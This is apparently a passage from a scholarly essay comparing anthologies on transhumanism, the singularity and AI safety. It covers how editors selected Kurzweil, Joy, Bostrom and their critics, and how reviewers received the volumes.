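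Kurzweil opens *Are We Spiritual Machines?* with a summary of his forecast. Four critics then write a chapter each, and Kurzweil replies to all of them. The critics are Searle; the biologist Michael Denton; the ecologist Thomas Ray, who had bred evolving computer programs; and William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design. In its description of the book, the publisher lists "several Discovery Institute Fellows" among the critics.

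That choice of critics shaped the debate. Before the book was published, Richards told a journalist in *Kiss me, you human* that the real issue was "fundamental metaphysical theological convictions", especially whether the mind can be reduced to computation. Joy would have asked how dangerous the machines were, but the book doesn't include him, although his essay had appeared two years earlier.

Dembski's chapter, "Kurzweil's Impoverished Spirituality", illustrates what the critics cared about. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil used "spiritual" to mean little more than conscious, and he expected machines to meditate, pray and visit real and virtual houses of worship. Dembski objected that a machine is only matter in motion. He argued that people long for freedom, immortality and God, and that matter can't satisfy those longings. He thought materialism's main virtue was its predictability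 and its main fault was its hollowness.

Kurzweil replied that Dembski was thinking of nineteenth-century automata, which had at most a few thousand parts and did the same thing every time. He said a machine with as many interacting parts as a brain might have longings too. He also denied that matter is predictable, since quantum events are random, and added that programs can use random numbers. He thinks everything people can do, including understanding and responding to emotions, comes from patterns of matter and energy that engineers could reproduce.

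This deals with predictability but not with hollowness. A roulette wheel is unpredictable, and nobody thinks it has a spiritual life. Kurzweil's claim about abilities also leaves open whether the machine would experience anything while using them. But Dembski's argument has a gap too. People can long for something that doesn't exist, so our longing for immortality doesn't show that we are more than matter.

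The argument continued after the book. In *The Primacy of the First Person*, Dembski explains that his chapter was a stripped-down version of an essay for the religious magazine *First Things*, whose readers already tended to oppose materialism. He had therefore written for people who shared the premises Kurzweil rejected. Kurzweil, Richards and Dembski also took questions online in *Live Moderated Chat*, hosted by ISCID, a society for the study of complexity and design. Thomas Ray, who was asleep in Kyoto at the time, sent written comments. Kurzweil has the last word in the printed book, which includes none of this later discussion.

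Kurzweil also helped to distribute the book. Before it was published, he announced in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that all of it would go online, and he later posted it on his own website. Richards was still unconvinced in 2019. In *Jay Richards* (2019), on the Discovery Institute's news site Mind Matters, he calls Kurzweil's vision "arresting" but classes it with fiction.

If Dembski and Searle were right that machines can't have an inner life, merging with machines, as Kurzweil proposes, would be a bad idea, but Joy's fears would be just as serious. A machine without experiences could still copy itself or outbid a farmer for land.

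### Volumes that bring the two sides together

*H±: Transhumanism and Its Critics* came from two special issues of an online journal. Metanexus, a non-profit institute interested in science and religion, published both the journal and the book. In the first issue, in 2008, the historian of philosophy Hava Tirosh-Samuelson and five other scholars criticised transhumanism. Metanexus' *Introduction to "H+: Transhumanism Answers Its Critics"* presents the second issue, in which ten transhumanists replied. The philosopher Russell Blackford, for example, answered the theologian Ted Peters. The book's introduction expresses the hope that the dialogue will "humanize the transhumanists and transform the humanists" among its readers.

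Bostrom's contribution fits this plan badly. He had published "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" in 2005 as a reply to earlier critics, including Fukuyama. Fukuyama has no chapter in the book, so readers get Bostrom's reply but have to find Fukuyama's argument in another publisher's book.

The critics also came from outside AI, from fields such as theology, literature, philosophy and the sociology of science. In *H+/–*, a review of the volume in a Czech journal, Žáčková writes that transhumanism will probably never quite lose its reputation as a folk philosophy for technology enthusiasts. But she notes that most of the movement's founders now work in universities and leading research institutes, where their ideas increasingly enter academic debate.

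One of the editors, William Grassie, also contributed to a collection in which critics dominate. IEET's *Volume of Criticism of H+ Published* lists the collection's chapters, including one on why technology is unlikely to make us immortal and Grassie's "Is Transhumanism Scientifically Plausible?". Bostrom co-founded the IEET, which is sympathetic to enhancement, so supporters of transhumanism were publicising a book against it.

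*Singularity Hypotheses* goes furthest in pairing claims with objections, as many chapters come with a commentary by another scholar. The contents page that co-editor Eric Steinhart posted, titled *The Singularity Hypothesis*, lists commentaries by the economist Robin Hanson on a chapter about the intelligence explosion and by the computer scientist William Rapaport on one about the threat from reward-driven machines. The book also discusses superintelligent machines and superintelligent posthumans separately, while Kurzweil treats them as one possibility. Eden, Moor and colleagues say they aim to restate the singularity hypothesis as a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture" and to examine its likely consequences, especially existential risks.

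Kurzweil's part in the book is a commentary on the physicist Theodore Modis, who argues that the singularity can't happen. Modis had compiled lists of historical milestones that Kurzweil used as evidence of acceleration. He thinks that growth which looks exponential is usually the early part of an S-shaped curve that will level off. The two are hard to tell apart at first. If a quantity N follows the standard S-curve towards a ceiling K, then

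N / (what the exponential would give) = 1 − N/K.

At 1 per cent of its ceiling, the S-curve is only 1 per cent below the exponential, and even at 10 per cent most real data would be too noisy to show the difference. At half the ceiling, the exponential is twice as high as the S-curve. Kurzweil usually answers that another technology then takes over. That has been true in the past, but Modis can reply that nothing guarantees it will happen again.

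The AI researcher Marcus Hutter welcomed *Singularity Hypotheses*, a volume by Eden, Moor and colleagues, because the singularity had "finally" become an acceptable topic to investigate. His endorsement is on the publisher's page, and because the publisher chose to print it, it is weak evidence of what scientists in general thought.

Schneider's *Science Fiction and Philosophy* includes Kurzweil's discussion of identity alongside essays on the same problem by Derek Parfit and Daniel Dennett, and the second edition adds Chalmers's paper on the singularity. In her own chapter, Schneider uses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which a man with a dangerous brain condition pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up in the new body, and the android remembers expecting this, but the original man is still in his old body and still ill. Schneider takes this as a reason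 to doubt Kurzweil's view that a person is a pattern. Students can compare her case with Kurzweil's story of Ray 2 in the same book.

Callaghan, Miller and colleagues (2017) edited *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey*, which has no chapter by any of the four men. It opens with Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey of the risks and of possible responses, including merging with machines. The book's contributors are scientists, philosophers and sociologists who start from the possibility of a singularity.

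### Joy, Kurzweil and Bostrom for computer scientists

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, collected work by Joy, Kurzweil and Bostrom in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (Yampolskiy, 2018). The book reprints eleven texts under the heading "Concerns of Luminaries", followed by seventeen new chapters under "Responses of Scholars". Joy's *Wired* essay comes first, then "The Deeply Intertwined Promise and Peril of GNR", the chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* in which Kurzweil rejects broad relinquishment and predicts that AI "will be us". Bostrom co-wrote the fourth chapter, on the ethics of AI, with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and wrote the eleventh, on whether AI developers should publish their work.

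In a catalogue entry for the electronic edition of Yampolskiy's *Artificial intelligence safety and security* (2019), the publisher says that no similar book concentrates on the technical side of the research from a computer science perspective, and that competing books approach it philosophically, for general readers. Yet the volume opens with two pieces of popular writing, an essay Joy wrote for a magazine and a chapter Kurzweil wrote for a popular book.

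Yampolskiy's preface connects them to engineering. In a review that the publisher quotes, J. Beidler says that the preface tells the history of AI through its failures and how people might have prevented them, and that readers need it to appreciate the book fully. Yampolskiy had taken a similar approach two years earlier in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016), which collected reported failures of AI systems and predicted that they would become steadily more frequent and more serious. (The second author appears to be a joke about Microsoft's spelling software.) The paper compares a failure in a narrow system to an ordinary security breach, which does moderate damage, but argues that a single failure of general AI could leave no chance to recover.

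This gives a security engineer a reason to read Joy, whose essay is also about irreversible accidents. But the essay is only partly relevant, because Joy wrote mostly about self-replication and had the least to say about the kind of failure that a programmer could fix.

The chapter on ethics replies to Kurzweil, who had written that intelligence is inherently impossible to control. Bostrom and Yudkowsky accept that a machine might be able to rewrite itself in any way it liked, but they deny that it would therefore want to become hostile. They give the example of Gandhi, who did not want to kill people and so would have refused a pill that made him want to. Hibbard had made much the same objection in his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. Yampolskiy's volume includes neither Hibbard's review nor a response from Kurzweil to Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

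Bostrom's paper on openness also bears on an old disagreement, because it deals with when publishing research makes the world more dangerous. Joy and Kurzweil had faced that question with the 1918 influenza genome. According to the student Michaël Trazzi's chapter-by-chapter review, *Book review AI safety and security* (Trazzi, 2018), openness helps small groups with few computers if an algorithmic breakthrough leads to an intelligence explosion, but favours the established laboratories if hardware matters most. Openness could therefore spread a dangerous ability in the way Joy feared, but only if the people who read the research also had the computers to use it.

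### Do the scholars respond?

Yampolskiy's headings present the scholars as responding to the luminaries, but reviewers disagree about whether they do. *International Affairs*, in an extract on the publisher's page, praises the contributions as "well integrated" and says that the chapters engage with each other. In a review titled *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (2018), the blogger at Bayesian Investor saw few signs that many contributors knew what the others had written, and even fewer that later papers responded to earlier ones. He compared the level of agreement in about half the papers to what medieval peasants would reach on airplane safety.

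The blogger is more accurate about the second part of the book. Pavuna (2019), in a Croatian review of *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*, also found the new chapters unconnected and thought readers could choose the ones that interested them. The reviewer for *International Affairs* describes the book as having three themes, although the contents page has two parts. Trazzi enjoyed seeing later chapters cite earlier ones, but he was writing about the reprinted texts, whose authors had often read one another long before Yampolskiy collected them.

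Pavuna did find one new chapter that bears on Kurzweil, who expects knowledge of defence to keep up with the dangers. In it, the philosopher Mark Walker argues that technology becomes exponentially more lethal, and that people always develop an offensive technology and use it on somebody before they have a defence. He concludes that sooner or later someone will be able to destroy humanity before anyone can prevent it.

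The word "always" is too strong, because a defence can come first when the threat already exists in nature. Doctors were vaccinating people against smallpox more than two hundred years before a laboratory assembled a related virus from DNA it had ordered. Walker's pattern is more plausible for weapons with no natural counterpart, such as a hostile superintelligence, since nobody can test a defence against something that doesn't exist yet. Trazzi read the same chapter as a superficial introduction to ethics that didn't address AI safety, so even careful readers could miss the connection with Kurzweil.

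Another chapter takes up Joy's worry about small groups. Émile Torres, who then wrote as Phil Torres, argues that technology will let more and more people destroy the world, and that only a friendly superintelligence could watch everyone closely enough to stop them. The Bayesian Investor review objects that Torres calculates as if each person's chance of causing extinction were independent of everyone else's. The effect can be enormous. Suppose that 1,000 people would try, each with a 1 per cent chance of success. If their chances are independent, the risk is

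1 − 0.99^1,000 ≈ 99.996 per cent.

But if they all used the same kind of weapon, and it had a 1 per cent chance of working at all, they would succeed or fail together and the risk would be 1 per cent. The risk from real attackers would fall somewhere between these two cases, because they would use different weapons but face many of the same obstacles. Pavuna adds that most of the rest of the book contradicts Torres's idea of handing control to a friendly superintelligence.

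Some of the praise for the volume is not independent. Häggström (2018), in *An essential collection on AI safety and security*, predicts that it will become essential reading, but he discloses that he wrote one of the chapters and tells readers to allow for this. He also admits that the quality is uneven. The publisher quotes his praise on its page but identifies him only as a professor of mathematical statistics. Another endorsement on the page comes from a colleague of Yampolskiy's at Louisville, who mentions the connection.

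### Who speaks for Joy and Fukuyama

Fukuyama's absence is most noticeable in *The Transhumanist Reader*. Both editors, Max More and Natasha Vita-More, are prominent transhumanists, and More had been one of Joy's sharpest critics. Skeptic Ink's *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013) lists the full contents and says "you couldn't get a lot more comprehensive" in its coverage of major authors, which is fair for authors on one side of the debate. The book's last part is titled "The World's Most Dangerous Idea", after the *Foreign Policy* series in which Fukuyama attacked transhumanism, but he wrote none of that part's five chapters. One of them is More's "A Letter to Mother Nature".

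Fukuyama's slogan calling transhumanism dangerous has become better known than his argument about equal rights. Readers who know only the slogan might think he opposes technology in general. Transhumanists have a reason to keep using it, since it makes their movement sound important. In Metanexus' *Engaging Transhumanism*, Tirosh-Samuelson complains that transhumanists responded to such attacks by ridiculing their critics in an acerbic style.

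Yampolskiy's volume has a similar gap. In it, Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they are made of neurons or silicon. Fukuyama would ask what happens when the abilities are very unequal. Nobody in the contents list raises that question on behalf of ordinary humans, although Torres's title borrows Fukuyama's phrase "the end of history".

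Yampolskiy's volume reprints Joy's own essay, so it represents him better than *The Transhumanist Reader*, which gives Kurzweil about three pages on relinquishment and Joy none. But Kurzweil still has the advantage in Yampolskiy's volume, because he writes second and has more room. In the Polish translation, *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2020), Joy's essay takes up 22 pages and Kurzweil's chapter takes up 34.

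The choice of texts also makes Kurzweil and Joy look further apart than they were. Yampolskiy includes Kurzweil's chapter and Joy's essay but leaves out their later joint article of October 2005. A reader of the volume would reasonably conclude that Joy wanted to restrict knowledge and Kurzweil didn't, and wouldn't learn that they had campaigned together against publishing a virus's genome. Yampolskiy also omits Brown and Duguid, who argued that ordinary politics can slow a technology without a plan to relinquish it.

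Joy's essay is also old, and it appears without an editor's note on how his forecasts, such as the one about the limits of silicon chips, had turned out. A newcomer needs to know which of an old essay's premises have failed, even if it still contains a good argument. A page of notes, or an afterword by Joy, would have been enough.

Joy comes first on the contents page because Yampolskiy arranged the reprinted texts by date and Joy's is the oldest, so his placement doesn't show that he shaped the field. Trazzi enjoyed the essay but found that it "was not much about AI". To show that Joy influenced AI safety research, a historian would have to find researchers who changed their work because of him, or at least trace who cites him and for what.

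### From enhancement to AI safety

The main subject of the volumes seems to change over time. *The Transhumanist Reader* has whole parts on enhancing the body and the mind, and in *H±* theologians and philosophers argue about what it means to be human. In the volumes from 2017 and 2018, enhancement is a side issue, and most authors ask how to control machines.

Bostrom's interests shifted over the years, but much less abruptly than they seem to in the anthologies. In the 2011 volume he defends the dignity of posthumans, in the 2013 volume he explains why he would like to be one, and in the 2018 volume he writes about AI. But he had published his paper on the dangers of superintelligence in 2003, before he wrote either of the papers on posthumans. The selections differ because the earlier editors wanted a transhumanist and the 2018 editor wanted a safety researcher.

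The name of the field changed as well. In *Alignment and safety part one what is AI safety*, a founding research director of the British government's AI institute recalls that people worried about extinction adopted the label "AI safety" around 2015. He sees this as an attempt to gain legitimacy by including ordinary problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. He thinks it partly succeeded but also diluted the term, so people later had to say "existential safety" when they meant extinction.

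By 2018 the label had become broad enough for Yampolskiy's volume to include both a chapter on how to stop intruders from taking over robots that run a popular research system and, a few chapters later, Torres's proposal for a machine to govern the world. The Bayesian Investor review puts the robot chapter under the heading "Why do these papers belong in this book?" Trazzi thought it belonged, because even the best-behaved AI would be no protection if somebody could break into the robot.

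Since 2020, editors have moved further from the original dispute. In *Artificial Superintelligence*, Yampolskiy and Duettmann reprint a journal's special issue on how people working towards safe superintelligence could coordinate, partly because the matter had become more urgent. In *The Era of Global Risk*, a collection on threats to humanity, Burden and colleagues (2023) trace the history of AI existential safety and describe most thinking about human-level AI before the turn of the millennium as extremely speculative. That judgement covers Good, Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

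Yampolskiy now takes a position between those of Kurzweil and Joy, whose essays open his book. Coffman reports in *Heading off catastrophe* that Yampolskiy wants developers to pause work on superintelligent general AI until they can show that it is safe, if they ever can, which is close to Joy's view. But he also wants them to keep building narrow AI, which he hopes will soon help to cure ageing, and this is closer to Kurzweil's view.

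Students can now learn the subject from a single textbook instead of an anthology. Hendrycks's (2025) *Introduction to AI safety, ethics, and society* has chapters on topics including safety engineering, machine ethics, collective action and governance. Unlike Yampolskiy's collection, a textbook can correct old forecasts and use the same terms throughout. But Hendrycks's readers get one author's account of the disagreements, and none of the main chapters is devoted to whether people should change human nature.
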